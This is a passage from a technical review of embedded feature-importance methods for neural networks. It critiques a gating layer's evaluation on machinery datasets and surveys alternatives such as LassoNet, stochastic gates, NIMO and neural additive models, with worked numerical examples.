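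None of the rankings worked on FD004. A ranking that gives no useful predictions until all 14 inputs are included scores 0.133, and the layer scored only slightly higher, at 0.1750. With fewer than 14 inputs, the layer's average relative performance, weighted as in the RQS, was about 0.05, which corresponds to roughly 20 times the plain network's error. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues infer that each input contributes almost nothing individually, and suggest that importance may vary with the operating condition and type of fault.

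The same result could equally mean that this network depends heavily on every input, since masking even the lowest-ranked one ruined its predictions. A network retrained on 13 inputs might have predicted well without it.

At the gas plant, the layer's relative performance with all ten inputs was 1.1979. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about 20%, but the measure divides the plain network's error by the error with the layer, so the error fell by about 17%. Both versions of AFS also cut the error, by 14% and 13%. The plain network may therefore have performed unusually badly in this test, and the gain may have little to do with the layer's particular design.

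The gas plant's ranking makes engineering sense. The top inputs describe the vessel where the amines absorb carbon dioxide and the reboiler that heats the amines for reuse. The temperature difference between the gas and the amines came last, and Figueroa Barraza and colleagues point out that the network can calculate it from the two temperatures. But any one of these three inputs follows approximately from the other two, so ranking the gas temperature last could have been equally reasonable. The pump's two vibration sensors pose the same problem.

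The gas plant data came at 20-minute intervals, and the researchers randomly split them into training and test samples. Many test samples were therefore close in time to training samples, which probably made every network look more accurate than it would be on data from a later period.

The layer takes little computation for a method that trains inside a network, since it adds only one parameter per input. On the bearings, it added 89 seconds to the training time, compared with 2,377 and 3,027 seconds for the two versions of AFS. It was also faster than the ReliefF filter, which took 595 seconds, but slower than the mutual information filter, which took 5, and the random forest, which took 10.

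### Rankings tested on different networks

The layer's high scores may partly reflect a difference in the networks used for testing. The researchers tested the layer's ranking on the network that had learned the gates. For the other methods, they describe training a network without the layer and masking its inputs in the order each method gave.

The results suggest that mutual information, ReliefF and the random forest shared the plain network. Their best relative performance is 1.0000 in almost every test, which is the plain network's score relative to itself. The exception is mutual information at the gas plant, where masking one input raised the performance to 1.0075. The best scores for AFS range from 0.9652 to 1.1664, so AFS apparently used its own network.

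This difference matters because a network trained with small gates on its low-ranked inputs already relies little on them, so masking them changes its predictions less. The plain network was not trained to rely on only a few inputs, so masking is likely to harm its predictions more, even if the ranking is good.

The pump example shows how large the effect can be. We use the ranking x₁, x₃, x₂, set masked inputs to zero, and measure performance as the share of the four cases that the network predicts exactly.

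| Network | Top 1 | Top 2 | All 3 | RQS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 1, 1 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Weights of 2, 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Both networks predict perfectly with all three inputs, and the ranking is the same. The RQS differs only because the second network does not use the second vibration sensor.

For the bearings, the gated network could lose its 71 lowest-ranked inputs, leaving 29, while the plain network could lose only 37 in ReliefF's order, leaving 63. This gap does not show that ReliefF's ranking was worse, because a network retrained on ReliefF's top 29 inputs might give equally good results. Retraining on the top inputs from each ranking, as Varma did with the pixels of handwritten digits, would be a fairer test. Running every ranking through both networks would also show how much of the gap came from the network.

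The comparison with AFS is less affected, since both methods seem to have kept their own networks, and the layer's lead over AFS is large on three of the four datasets. However, the researchers left out the hidden layers of AFS's attention networks, partly because AFS's creators had not specified their size. The results for FD004 are also uncertain, as the two versions of AFS score 0.1645 and 0.1586 in Figueroa Barraza's thesis but 0.1679 and 0.1726 in the 2021 paper. The layer comes first in both, but its lead in the paper is smaller than the change in either AFS score.

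The researchers also did not compare the layer with any post-hoc method. They excluded LIME and Shapley values because these depend on a model's predictions and may change with the dataset. A post-hoc ranking of the gated network would still have been a useful comparison, because it could have been tested on the same network as the gates.

### Gates outside their range

Figueroa Barraza and colleagues state that the gates and λ both lie between 0 and 1. The settings they list do not guarantee this for the gates and contradict it for λ.

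| Test | Activation function of the layer | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Bearings | Tanh | 0.000001 |
| FD001 | Sigmoid | 0.00001 |
| FD004 | Linear | 0.001 |
| Gas plant | Tanh | 20,000 |

Of these functions, only the sigmoid keeps its outputs between 0 and 1. Tanh outputs values between −1 and 1, and a linear function can output any value. The paper mentions no other mechanism that would keep the gates in range.

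Negative gates would undermine the ranking. If the pump's thermometer had a gate of −1 followed by a weight of −1, the negative signs would cancel and the network would use the temperature exactly as if both were 1. Sorting by gate value would still put the thermometer last. The penalty would not reliably prevent this, since it is zero for gates of 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 1. With 100 inputs, each gate starts at 0.01, so it needs to move only slightly to become negative.

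The sigmoid also causes a difficulty. If it acts on the stored number to produce the gate, a starting value of 1/14 becomes a gate of about 0.52, and the 14 gates for FD001 initially add up to about 7 instead of 1. If it acts on the product of the gate and the input, as activation functions usually do, it limits the layer's output but not the gate.

The λ of 20,000 is probably not a misprint, since Figueroa Barraza repeats both this value and the stated range of 0 to 1 in the thesis. The scale of the loss is a likely explanation. The gas plant's network predicts carbon dioxide in parts per million, with an acceptable limit of 2,500. If the researchers did not rescale this target, an error of 100 parts per million would add 10,000 to the squared error, and a λ below 1 would have almost no effect. The right λ depends on the units of the loss, so a fixed range of 0 to 1 makes little sense.

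On the bearings, by contrast, the penalty was so small that even gates adding up to 10 would have increased the loss by only 0.000009. Figueroa Barraza suggests that the penalty encouraged the network to rely on few inputs in this test, but it was probably too weak to have much effect. The method is formally both a model renovation and an interpretable representation in all four tests, but on the bearings it was almost entirely a model renovation.

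### A later test on a water pump

Figueroa Barraza later built the layer into a larger network that classifies a machine's condition and generates a counterfactual at the same time. One test used 13 measurements from a pump that injects water into offshore oil wells, and the network had to distinguish a healthy pump from three degrees of fault. Adding the layer lowered the network's accuracy only slightly, from 97.97% to 97.92%. An ordinary network that produced no counterfactuals reached 98.20%.

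Figueroa Barraza also used the counterfactuals to rank the inputs. In each counterfactual, he restored every input except one to its original value. If the prediction still changed, he counted the remaining input as necessary. The ranking by necessity correlated with the ranking by gates at 0.83. In one training run, a vibration sensor on the drive-end bearing was necessary in 70% of cases, while a second sensor on the same bearing was necessary in only 3%.

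He then compared the two rankings on the same network, which avoids the main flaw of the 2021 tests. Their RQS values were similar in one run, and the gates scored higher in another. This is better evidence that the gates reflect what the network uses, but the rankings are not independent, because during training he multiplied the penalty for changing an input in a counterfactual by that input's gate. The gates therefore helped determine the counterfactuals later used to check them.

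## Other ways to build feature importance into a network

Figueroa Barraza and colleagues' layer is one of many embedded methods for neural networks. Some others also use gates, and the rest derive their importance scores from the ordinary weights attached to each input, from a connection that bypasses the hidden layers, or from a second network.

### One gate for each input

Li, Chen and Wasserman (2015), in *Deep Feature Selection*, set the pattern with a network for identifying enhancers and promoters, stretches of DNA that regulate genes. Their first layer connects each input to a single neuron, so the rest of the network receives wᵢxᵢ instead of xᵢ. The loss gains both an L1 and an L2 penalty on these gates,

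λ₁·Σ|wᵢ| + λ₂·Σwᵢ²,

and the user ranks the inputs by |wᵢ|.

The L2 part tends to keep both inputs when they repeat each other, as the pump's two vibration sensors do. Chang, Rampasek and Goldenberg (2017), in *Dropout Feature Ranking for Deep Learning Models*, describe the method with L1 alone and object that it leaves out correlated inputs, which biologists often want to see. They also point out that the gates are unbounded.

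The lasso can rank features by the order in which their coefficients reach zero as the penalty rises. Chang and colleagues note that doing the same for a deep network would take hundreds of penalty settings, so users rank features by the final size of their gates instead. Wojtas and Chen (2020) state in *Feature Importance Ranking for Deep Learning* that using shrunken weights to measure importance is theoretically justified only for linear models. In a simulation by Chang and colleagues where the target depended on products of inputs, Deep Feature Selection separated useful inputs from noise fairly well, but its ranking of the top five correlated at only 0.45 with the true order.

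The penalty may contribute little to the ranking. Varma trained a similar layer with and without an L1 penalty, then retrained the network on the top tenth of the inputs. The penalty changed accuracy from 94.9% to 96.3% on smartphone sensor data, from 83.5% to 83.3% on speech and from 87.7% to 87.9% on handwritten digits. Removing the smallest gates in four stages during training raised accuracy on the digits much more, to 94.1%.

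CancelOut keeps its gates between 0 and 1. *MAFS* (2026), which proposes a newer method combining attention with filters, gives the output of the CancelOut layer as

x ⊙ σ(w), where σ(w) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ).

No gate can be negative or amplify its input, which avoids the 2021 layer's problem of cancelling signs. CancelOut also adds two terms to the loss. One of them, an L1 penalty on w, works against its purpose because it pushes every gate towards 0.5. Stored weights of −3, 0 and 3 give gates of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, but their penalties are 3, 0 and 3.

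*How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (2023) therefore replaces the L1 penalty with the plain sum of the weights, which keeps falling as gates close. It also tests a version with no penalty, in which a softmax makes the gates add up to 1, so one gate can rise only if others fall. The penalty version belongs to both ad-hoc classes, while the softmax version is only a model renovation.

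### Penalties without a new layer

A designer can also leave the network as it is and penalise all the weights leaving an input as a group. Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, write this penalty as

λ·Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖₂,

where wⱼ holds the first-layer weights on input j and ‖wⱼ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For weights of 3 and 4, it is 5. This number can serve as the input's importance, and if it is zero, the network cannot use the input. An ordinary L1 penalty might set most of an input's weights to zero but leave one, and the engineer would still need the sensor. The group penalty tends to remove all of them together, because shrinking the whole group towards zero lowers the penalty at a constant rate, as L1 does for a single weight.

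Gradient descent rarely makes a weight exactly zero, and *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) notes that users of L1 penalties on input weights have to choose a cut-off after training. For example, if the penalty moves a weight by 0.05 at each step, a weight of 0.03 becomes −0.02, then 0.03 again, and so on. A proximal step solves this by setting the weight to zero whenever the penalty would push it past zero.

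A method is selection-consistent if, given enough data, it almost certainly selects the inputs that matter and no others. *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that nobody had established this for the group penalty in neural networks. An adaptive version fits the network twice, penalising inputs more heavily the second time if the first fit gave them small weights.

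In *Unveiling the Power of Sparse Neural Networks for Feature Selection*, Atashgahi, Liu and colleagues train networks that are sparse from the start, repeatedly dropping some connections and growing others, without a gate or a penalty. One of their scores sums the absolute weights leaving each input, and another averages the absolute gradients of the outputs. With the gradient score, sparse networks chose better inputs than dense ones on 11 of 18 datasets, but did worse on high-dimensional biological data.

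Both scores worked better when the researchers summed them over all of training. A user cannot recompute these sums from the finished model, because they depend on earlier versions of the network, most of which no longer exist. Sparse training is an interpretable representation under the earlier rule for hard constraints.

*FairFS* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) penalises the importance scores themselves in recommender systems, where engineers may have thousands of features to choose from. Wang, Jia and colleagues object to gates because later layers can undo their effect. In a model trained on advertising data, the first layer after the gates scaled the features quite differently from how the gates had.

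Their own score estimates how much the loss changes when an uninformative baseline replaces the feature. They multiply the distance to the baseline by the average gradient along the way. Suppose the loss is x² + 3 and x moves from 2 to a baseline of 0. The loss falls by 4, from 7 to 3. The gradient at the starting point is 4, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 8, twice the true change. The gradients at 2, 1 and 0 are 4, 2 and 0. Their average is 2, and multiplying it by the distance gives the correct answer of 4.

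During training, FairFS adds λ·Σ‖Iᵢ‖₂ to the loss, where Iᵢ is the score of feature i. To save computation, this term uses only the gradient at the starting point, an approximation that Wang and colleagues criticise in other methods. They compute the more accurate scores after training, on validation data. FairFS is therefore an interpretable representation whose final ranking comes from a post-hoc calculation.

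### LassoNet's skip connection

Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, connect each input directly to the output as well as to the hidden layers. The network computes

f(x) = Σⱼ θⱼxⱼ + g(x),

where θⱼ is the skip weight of input j and g is an ordinary feedforward network. Training minimises

loss + λ·Σⱼ|θⱼ|, with |Wⱼₖ| ≤ M·|θⱼ| for every hidden neuron k,

where Wⱼₖ is the first-layer weight from input j to neuron k. If θⱼ is zero, all the hidden weights on that input must be zero too, so the network cannot use it anywhere. Setting M to 0 leaves only the lasso, while an unlimited M gives an ordinary unregularised network. Lemhadri and colleagues found that M = 10 worked well on a variety of datasets.

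They first train the network without the penalty, then raise λ in small steps. After each gradient step, a proximal step adjusts the weights on every input. If the gradient step leaves an input with a skip weight v and hidden weights uₖ, the proximal step finds the θ and Wₖ that minimise

½(v − θ)² + ½Σₖ(uₖ − Wₖ)² + t·|θ|

while respecting the bound. Here t is the learning rate multiplied by λ.

Suppose the pump's thermometer has a skip weight of 0.5 and hidden weights of 0.4 and −0.1, and M is 1. With t = 0.2, the lasso would lower the skip weight to 0.3, but the bound would then require lowering the first hidden weight to 0.3 too. The best compromise sets both to (0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2)/2 = 0.35. The second hidden weight is already within the bound and stays at −0.1. The table shows the weights after a single proximal step for several values of t.

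| t | Skip weight under the lasso | Skip weight in LassoNet | Hidden weights in LassoNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35, −0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25, −0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10, −0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |

At t = 1.0, the thermometer's skip weight and hidden-layer weights all become zero. In general, one step removes an input if t is at least |v| + M·Σ|uₖ|, which here is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. The lasso would have dropped the thermometer at t = 0.5, but LassoNet keeps it longer because its hidden-layer weights raise the threshold. In practice t is much smaller, so removing an input takes many steps.

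The user sees which inputs the network still uses at each λ and can rank them by how long they stay in use. Lemhadri and colleagues added 13 columns of random noise to a dataset of Boston house prices with 13 real predictors. The test error was lowest with 13 inputs selected, 12 of them real. Training the whole series of networks takes little more computation than training one, because each starts from the previous one. *Hierarchical sparse spatiotemporal graph neural network for brain graph classification* extends the design with group penalties on every layer.

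Xu and colleagues object that tying the hidden layers to the linear part restricts what the network can learn. A large M weakens this objection. Even in the coin-flip example, where neither flip has any linear effect on the target, a hidden weight of 1 requires a skip weight of only 0.1 when M = 10, and the hidden layers can cancel the small linear effect that this adds. But a large M also makes θⱼ harder to interpret, because a skip weight may be non-zero only to let the hidden layers use the input.

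LassoNet belongs to both ad-hoc classes. The skip connection is a new operation, while the penalty and the bound on the hidden weights only affect which weights the network learns.

### Random gates

The most direct way to obtain a short list of inputs would be to penalise the number of open gates. But this number changes in jumps, so its gradient gives the optimiser no direction. *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* avoids the problem by making the gates random during training:

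zᵢ = max(0, min(1, μᵢ + εᵢ)),

where μᵢ is trainable and εᵢ is fresh noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected number of open gates changes smoothly with μ, so the loss can include

λ·Σ Φ(μᵢ/σ),

where Φ(μᵢ/σ) is the probability that gate i is above zero. With σ = 0.5, a gate with μ = 0.5 is open with a probability of 0.84, and one with μ = −0.5 with a probability of 0.16. After training, the user removes the noise and reads the gates as 0.5 and 0.

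On synthetic data, the gates settled at 0 or 1. When the signal is weak, training until they settle may cause overfitting, so the paper recommends stopping early and using a cut-off such as 0.5.

The penalty hardly affects a gate that is already open. With σ = 0.5, raising μ from 1 to 1.5 adds only about 0.02 to the sum, while an L1 penalty would add 0.5. The noise also makes it harder for later weights to compensate for a small gate. If training shrinks μ to 0.1 and multiplies the weights behind the gate by ten, those weights amplify the noise tenfold too.

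The kind of noise affects how consistently the gates select the same inputs. Earlier random gates used logistic noise, which produces extreme values more often, and the selected inputs varied considerably between training runs. Stochastic gates are still used, for example in *GRAFT* (2026), which places them in a model that predicts how long patients survive. *GRAFT* applies the same gates to every patient in a batch so that they measure importance for the population.

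Pad, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *SAND*, use noise without adding a penalty. Their layer computes

x̃ᵢ = aᵢxᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)zᵢ, with Σaᵢ² = k,

where zᵢ is random noise and k is the number of inputs the user wants. An input with a gate of 1 passes through unchanged, and one with a gate of 0 becomes pure noise. With three inputs and k = 2, equal gates would each be about 0.82. If one rises, the others must fall, which makes them noisier and less useful, so they fall further. Eventually about k gates are close to 1 and the rest are close to 0. The user sets the small ones to exactly zero and keeps the network without retraining it.

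Pad and colleagues stress that their loss function is unchanged, but they also show that the noise acts like a penalty. In a linear model trained on squared error, the noise adds on average

σ²·Σ wᵢ²(1 − aᵢ)²

to the loss, where wᵢ is the weight on input i. A designer who wrote this term into the loss and left out the noise would be training the same linear model, but the method would then belong to both classes. As Pad and colleagues present it, SAND is only a model renovation.

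The Concrete Autoencoder also selects a fixed number of inputs. Abid, Balin and Zou (2019), in *Concrete Autoencoders for Differentiable Feature Selection and Reconstruction*, train it to reconstruct all the inputs from k of them. Each of its k selector neurons outputs a weighted average of the inputs, with weights

mⱼ = exp((log αⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σᵢ exp((log αᵢ + gᵢ)/T),

where the αs are trainable, the gs are random noise, and T is called the temperature. Leaving the noise aside, αs of 2, 1 and 1 give weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 when T is 1. When T is 0.1, the first weight is 0.998, so the neuron has practically chosen one input. Abid and colleagues lower T from 10 to 0.01 during training, which lets each neuron try different mixtures before it settles. At a constant high temperature the neurons never settle on single inputs, and at a constant low one they settle too early on poor ones.

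The method produces a set of inputs, not a full ranking. For the pump with k = 2, the best set is the thermometer and either vibration sensor, because the omitted sensor's reading is then known. This kind of importance is also unusual, because an input that predicts wear well might not be chosen if it reveals little about the other inputs. Abid and colleagues call the method embedded "but without resorting to regularization", and it is purely a model renovation.

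Chang and colleagues' dropout ranking uses similar random gates but trains them on a finished network. Dropout sets random values inside a network to zero during training. Chang and colleagues apply it to the inputs and learn a separate dropout rate for each, starting from 0.5. They minimise the network's prediction loss plus λ times the average number of inputs kept, so inputs that the prediction depends on end up with low dropout rates. The user then ranks the inputs by dropout rate, from lowest to highest.

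Because only the dropout rates change, this is a post-hoc explanation, like Suwa and colleagues' removable gates. *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* describes a ranking method of this kind as "not fully embedded".

### Attention modules

*AFS* (Gui, Ge and Hu, 2019) computes gates from the inputs x. Each input has its own small attention network, which outputs the probability of selecting that input. The main network then receives p(x) ⊙ x, where p(x) contains these probabilities. The probabilities can differ between examples, so the method has to combine them to rank the inputs for a whole dataset.

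Liao, Latty and Yang (2020), in *Feature Selection Using Batch-Wise Attenuation and Feature Mask Normalization*, argue that a separate attention network for each input is impractical when there are many inputs. Their module uses one small network for all of them. It scores every input for each example, averages each input's scores over a batch, and turns the averages into gates with a softmax. For example, average scores of 1, 1 and 0 become gates of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. After training, they compute the gates once over the whole training set and rank the inputs by their gates. The module adds nothing to the loss, so it is a model renovation.

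AFS has an L2 penalty, according to Liao and colleagues. If the penalty's only purpose is to prevent overfitting, AFS is also just a model renovation.

Later designs are meant to account for how inputs depend on one another. *Sequential Attention for Feature Selection* (2022) selects a single set of inputs for the whole dataset. According to Pad and colleagues, it works in rounds, and in each round it estimates how much an input would add to those already chosen. In the pump, the second vibration sensor should score close to zero once the first has been selected.

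In *Iterative Feature Exclusion Ranking for Deep Tabular Learning*, Shaninah, Baraka and Noor (2024) hide one input at a time and compute attention scores from the rest. They average the lists of scores, apply a softmax and multiply the result by the inputs. This requires one attention unit per input, which brings back the overhead that Liao and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### NIMO's linear coefficients

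Xu and colleagues designed NIMO to keep the coefficients of a linear model readable while a neural network adjusts them for each example. The model computes

f(x) = β₀ + Σⱼ xⱼβⱼ(1 + gⱼ(x₋ⱼ)), with gⱼ(0) = 0,

where x₋ⱼ is the example without input j, and gⱼ is the network's correction. They first rescale every input to have an average of zero. When all the other inputs are at their averages, the correction is therefore zero, and βⱼ is the exact effect of raising input j by one unit. If βⱼ is 2 and the correction for a particular patient is 0.5, the coefficient for that patient is 3.

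The correction for an input cannot depend on that input, or βⱼ would no longer describe the input's whole effect. NIMO therefore cannot learn a term such as xⱼ² unless the designer supplies it as an extra input. Likewise, it could not learn that wear rises with temperature and then levels off without such an input.

The loss includes an L1 penalty on the coefficients and a group penalty on the first layer of the correction network. Xu and colleagues found that later layers could compensate for weights that the group penalty had shrunk, so they also add noise to the first layer's output during training.

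A user needs to read both sets of weights, because an input with a coefficient of zero may still matter. For example, the target might be the product of two coin flips, each coded as 1 for heads and −1 for tails. NIMO can fit this perfectly with β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0 if the correction g₁ is 0 when the second flip is heads and −2 when it is tails. The target depends equally on both flips, but the second flip's importance appears only in the correction network's weights. In LassoNet, by contrast, a skip weight of zero guarantees that the input has no effect on the network's output.

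NIMO belongs to both classes. The corrections are a new operation, and the penalties make the coefficients and the correction network sparse.

### Choosing features for each example

Wojtas and Chen distinguish population-wise methods, which find one set of features for all examples, from instance-wise methods, which find a separate set for each example. L2X, INVASE and TabNet are well-known instance-wise methods. They differ in how they relate to the model that makes the predictions.

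L2X trains a selector network to explain a finished model. For each example, the selector picks a fixed number of features from which another network can best reproduce the model's output. L2X is post-hoc because it doesn't change the original model. INVASE trains a selector and a predictor together. *DynaTab* (2026) describes INVASE's selector as using reinforcement learning, in which it tries out selections and learns from how well they work. A penalty on the number of selected features keeps the selections small, but a selector that sees the whole example might encode the answer in its choice of features. TabNet builds the selection into the predictor, which processes an example in several steps and applies a new attention mask to the inputs at each one. Its loss can include a term that favours sparse masks.

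*Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates* (2023) offers a compromise between one feature ranking for all examples and a separate ranking for each. A second network sets the gates according to a context, so all examples with the same context share a ranking. In one of its experiments, the context was a flavour and the features were the activity of individual brain cells.

Wojtas and Chen warn that averaging local scores into a ranking for the dataset may not work, because local explanations are often inconsistent with global ones. For example, if the pump has two operating modes, a network might use only vibration in one and only temperature in the other. If the modes are equally common, both inputs have an average score of 0.5, which describes neither mode.

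Instance-wise selection also fits the original meaning of "embedded" less well. Guyon and Elisseeff wanted feature selection to make predictors cheaper as well as easier to understand. An engineer can remove the sensors that a population-wise method rejects, but has to keep every sensor for an instance-wise method, because the selector takes all their readings as input and may choose any of them for the next example. *Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates* still calls its method embedded, which is reasonable if the word only means that selection happens inside the model.

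Authors also disagree about which methods count as embedded. Wang and colleagues include permutation importance, although it needs only a trained model. *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* calls random forests a wrapper method, while Wojtas and Chen, like Guyon and Elisseeff, treat them as embedded.

In their experiments, Lemhadri and colleagues used LassoNet to choose the inputs and then trained a new network on them. The selection was embedded in the first network but worked like a filter for the second. Anyone who calls a method embedded should also state whether it scores features for a whole dataset or for each example, and whether the deployed network is the one that learned the scores.

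### Why most methods use both branches

A gate gives the user one number per input but does not by itself make the network use fewer inputs. A penalty in the loss can do that, but without a gate or skip weight the user has to combine many weights to score each input. Most designers therefore change both the network and the loss.

Several methods without a penalty limit the inputs in some other way. The Concrete Autoencoder has a fixed number of selector neurons, SAND fixes the sum of the squared gates, and Liao and colleagues' softmax means that increasing one gate decreases the others. These limits have much the same effect as a loss term, but they count as model renovation in the taxonomy because they are part of the network. Of the 17 built-in methods in the table, nine belong to both classes, and AFS would be a tenth if its penalty serves interpretability.

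| Method | Part added to the network | Term added to the loss | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figueroa Barraza and colleagues' layer | One gate per input | Distance of the gates' sum from 1 | Both |
| Deep Feature Selection | One gate per input | L1 and L2 on the gates | Both |
| CancelOut, sigmoid version | One gate per input, between 0 and 1 | Two penalties on the stored weights | Both |
| Group penalty | None | Size of each input's group of weights | Interpretable representation |
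| Sparse training | None | None, but a limit on the number of weights | Interpretable representation |
| FairFS | None | Estimated importance of each feature | Interpretable representation |
| LassoNet | Skip connection | L1 on the skip weights, with a bound on the hidden weights | Both |
| Stochastic gates | One random gate per input | Expected number of open gates | Both |
| SAND | One gate per input, with noise | None | Model renovation |
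| Concrete Autoencoder | Layer of selector neurons | None | Model renovation |
| AFS | One attention network per input | L2 | Model renovation, possibly both |
| Liao and colleagues' module | One attention network for all inputs | None | Model renovation |
| Shaninah and colleagues' module | One attention unit per input | None | Model renovation |
| NIMO | Network that corrects linear coefficients | L1 on the coefficients and a group penalty | Both |
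| Conditional stochastic gates | Gates set by a second network | Penalty on open gates | Both |
| INVASE | Selector network | Number of selected features | Both |
| TabNet | Attention masks at several steps | Sparsity of the masks | Both |
| Dropout ranking | Random gates on a finished network | Number of inputs kept, used only to train the gates | Post-hoc |
| L2X | Separate selector for a finished model | None in the model's own loss | Post-hoc |

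## Architectural changes that do not weight the inputs

Many model renovations make part of the network readable, such as a curve, a concept, a stored example or a rule, without adding a gate or coefficient for each input. Whether a user can also read feature importance from the network depends on how that part connects to the inputs.

### An exact linear rule in each region

Fan and colleagues list piecewise linear networks as a model renovation. Such a network acts as a linear model within each region of the input space. Every ReLU network is piecewise linear. Suppose the pump's readings now measure differences from normal, so they can be negative. Each of the pump network's two neurons is either active or outputs zero, which gives four regions.

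| Vibration neuron | Temperature neuron | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ |
| Active | Zero | x₁ + x₂ |
| Zero | Active | x₃ |
| Zero | Zero | 0 |

Within a region, the coefficients describe exactly how the output responds to each input. But the temperature's coefficient is 1 when the pump is warmer than normal and 0 when it is cooler, so no single coefficient describes the temperature's effect in every region.

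*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) presents OpenBox, which computes such rules for deeper networks. For a given set of active neurons, each layer is a linear function of the one before, so the whole network is linear up to its final softmax. Whether a neuron is active depends on a linear inequality in the inputs, and together these inequalities define the region where the rule applies. OpenBox finds the rule for every region that contains training data and adds a rule when a new input falls in another region.

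A network with N ReLU neurons has at most 2^N regions, but the data may fall into far fewer. One of Chu and colleagues' networks had 22 hidden neurons, which allows about 4.2 million regions, and its 20,000 training points fell into 266. Training the same architecture with non-negative, sparse weights reduced this to 41. On pictures of coats and pullovers, the constrained network was about as accurate as the ordinary one (86.7% against 86.8%), and its coefficients highlighted recognisable parts such as collars. But these networks were tiny. In a large network, almost every input could lie in its own region, so the list of rules would be little more than a separate gradient for each input.

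Fan and colleagues' classification of OpenBox, Chu and colleagues' method, is hard to defend. They write that Chu and colleagues proposed piecewise linear activation functions, but OpenBox starts from a network whose structure and parameters are fixed, so it is post-hoc. It is also exact, because its full set of rules is mathematically equivalent to the network. This makes it another exception to Fan and colleagues' view that every post-hoc explanation is somewhat inaccurate.

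### One curve for each input

Additive networks are a clearer case of model renovation. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, give each input its own small network and add up the outputs:

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ).

A user can plot each small network's output as a curve, and the curves together with β describe the model completely.

Suppose another pump has one vibration sensor, v, and a thermometer, t, and each reads 0, 1 or 2 equally often. After training, the vibration network computes 2·max(0, v) and the temperature network computes 3·max(0, t − 1). Agarwal and colleagues subtract each curve's average over the training data, so that a contribution of zero means "average", and adjust β to compensate. The averages here are 2 and 1, so β is 3.

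| Reading | Vibration network's output | Vibration's contribution | Temperature network's output | Temperature's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

For v = 2 and t = 0, the prediction is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. The high vibration adds exactly 2 to the average prediction, and the low temperature subtracts 1. A vibration reading of 2 would add 2 at any temperature.

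Ranking the inputs over a whole dataset still requires choosing how to average their contributions. The mean absolute contribution is 4/3 for both inputs, so they tie. The mean squared contribution is 8/3 for vibration and 2 for temperature, so vibration ranks first.

The curves are exact only for the network that produced them. If two inputs always agree, as the original pump's vibration sensors do, the network can split their effect between the two curves in any proportion. The curves also depend on the type of neuron. Agarwal and colleagues found that ordinary ReLU networks missed sharp jumps, so they designed a unit that computes e^w·(x − b) before its activation function. Raising w from 3 to 4 increases the slope from about 20 to 55, so a small change in the weight can produce a jump. On intensive care data, these units gave much more jagged curves than ordinary ones at a similar accuracy.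 Agarwal and colleagues therefore train several networks and plot their curves together to show where they differ.

They also compared additive networks with less restricted models. Higher is better for AUC, and lower is better for error.

| Prediction | Measure | Linear model | Additive network | Ordinary network | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | AUC | 0.791 | 0.830 | 0.832 | 0.844 |
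| Financial fraud | AUC | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| Credit score | Error | 4.344 | 3.490 | 3.324 | 3.345 |
| House price | Error | 0.728 | 0.562 | 0.492 | 0.532 |

The additive network did about as well as the ordinary one on the first two tasks, but its error on house prices was 14% higher. It cannot represent interactions, and the price of a house probably depends on latitude and longitude together.

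Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models*, allow interactions by applying each curve to a weighted sum of the inputs, called a projection:

f(x) = μ + Σₖ γₖ·hₖ(βₖ·x).

*Adaptive Explainable Neural Networks (AxNNs)* (2020) points out that a network with one curve per input is a special case. Vaughan and colleagues add L1 penalties on the βs and γs so that each projection uses few inputs and unnecessary curves are removed, which places their method in both ad-hoc classes. In a test with three useful inputs and two noise inputs, the network kept three of its five curves, one for each useful input.

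Importance is harder to read when a projection contains several inputs. A product is a difference of two squares,

x₃x₄ = ¼(x₃ + x₄)² − ¼(x₃ − x₄)²,

and in another test the network learned two such curves to represent a product. Vaughan and colleagues also plot the effect of each input with the others set to zero. For x₃, the two squares then cancel and the plot is flat, although the prediction depends on x₃ whenever x₄ is not zero. *Enhancing Explainability of Neural Networks through Architecture Constraints* (2019) ranks the curves by an importance ratio, but this ranks projections rather than inputs. It also reports that the original design suffers from correlated projections.

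### Concepts and their relevance

Self-explaining networks multiply each concept hᵢ(x) by its relevance θᵢ(x) and, in the simplest version, add up the products. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) derive the design from a linear model by letting its coefficients vary with the input. They warn that without further constraints, the result is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

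Suppose a network has one input and uses that input as its concept, so that f(x) = θ(x)·x, where θ(x) is the relevance. If the network learns θ(x) = x, it computes x². At x = 3 the relevance is 3, but the output rises at a rate of 6, so the relevance is misleading as a coefficient. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore penalise the gap between the output's true gradient and the gradient that the relevances imply. In this example the gap is |x·θ′(x)|, which is 3 at x = 3. It is zero everywhere only if θ is constant, which would make the network a linear model. The stronger the penalty, the less the network can depart from a linear model to fit the data.

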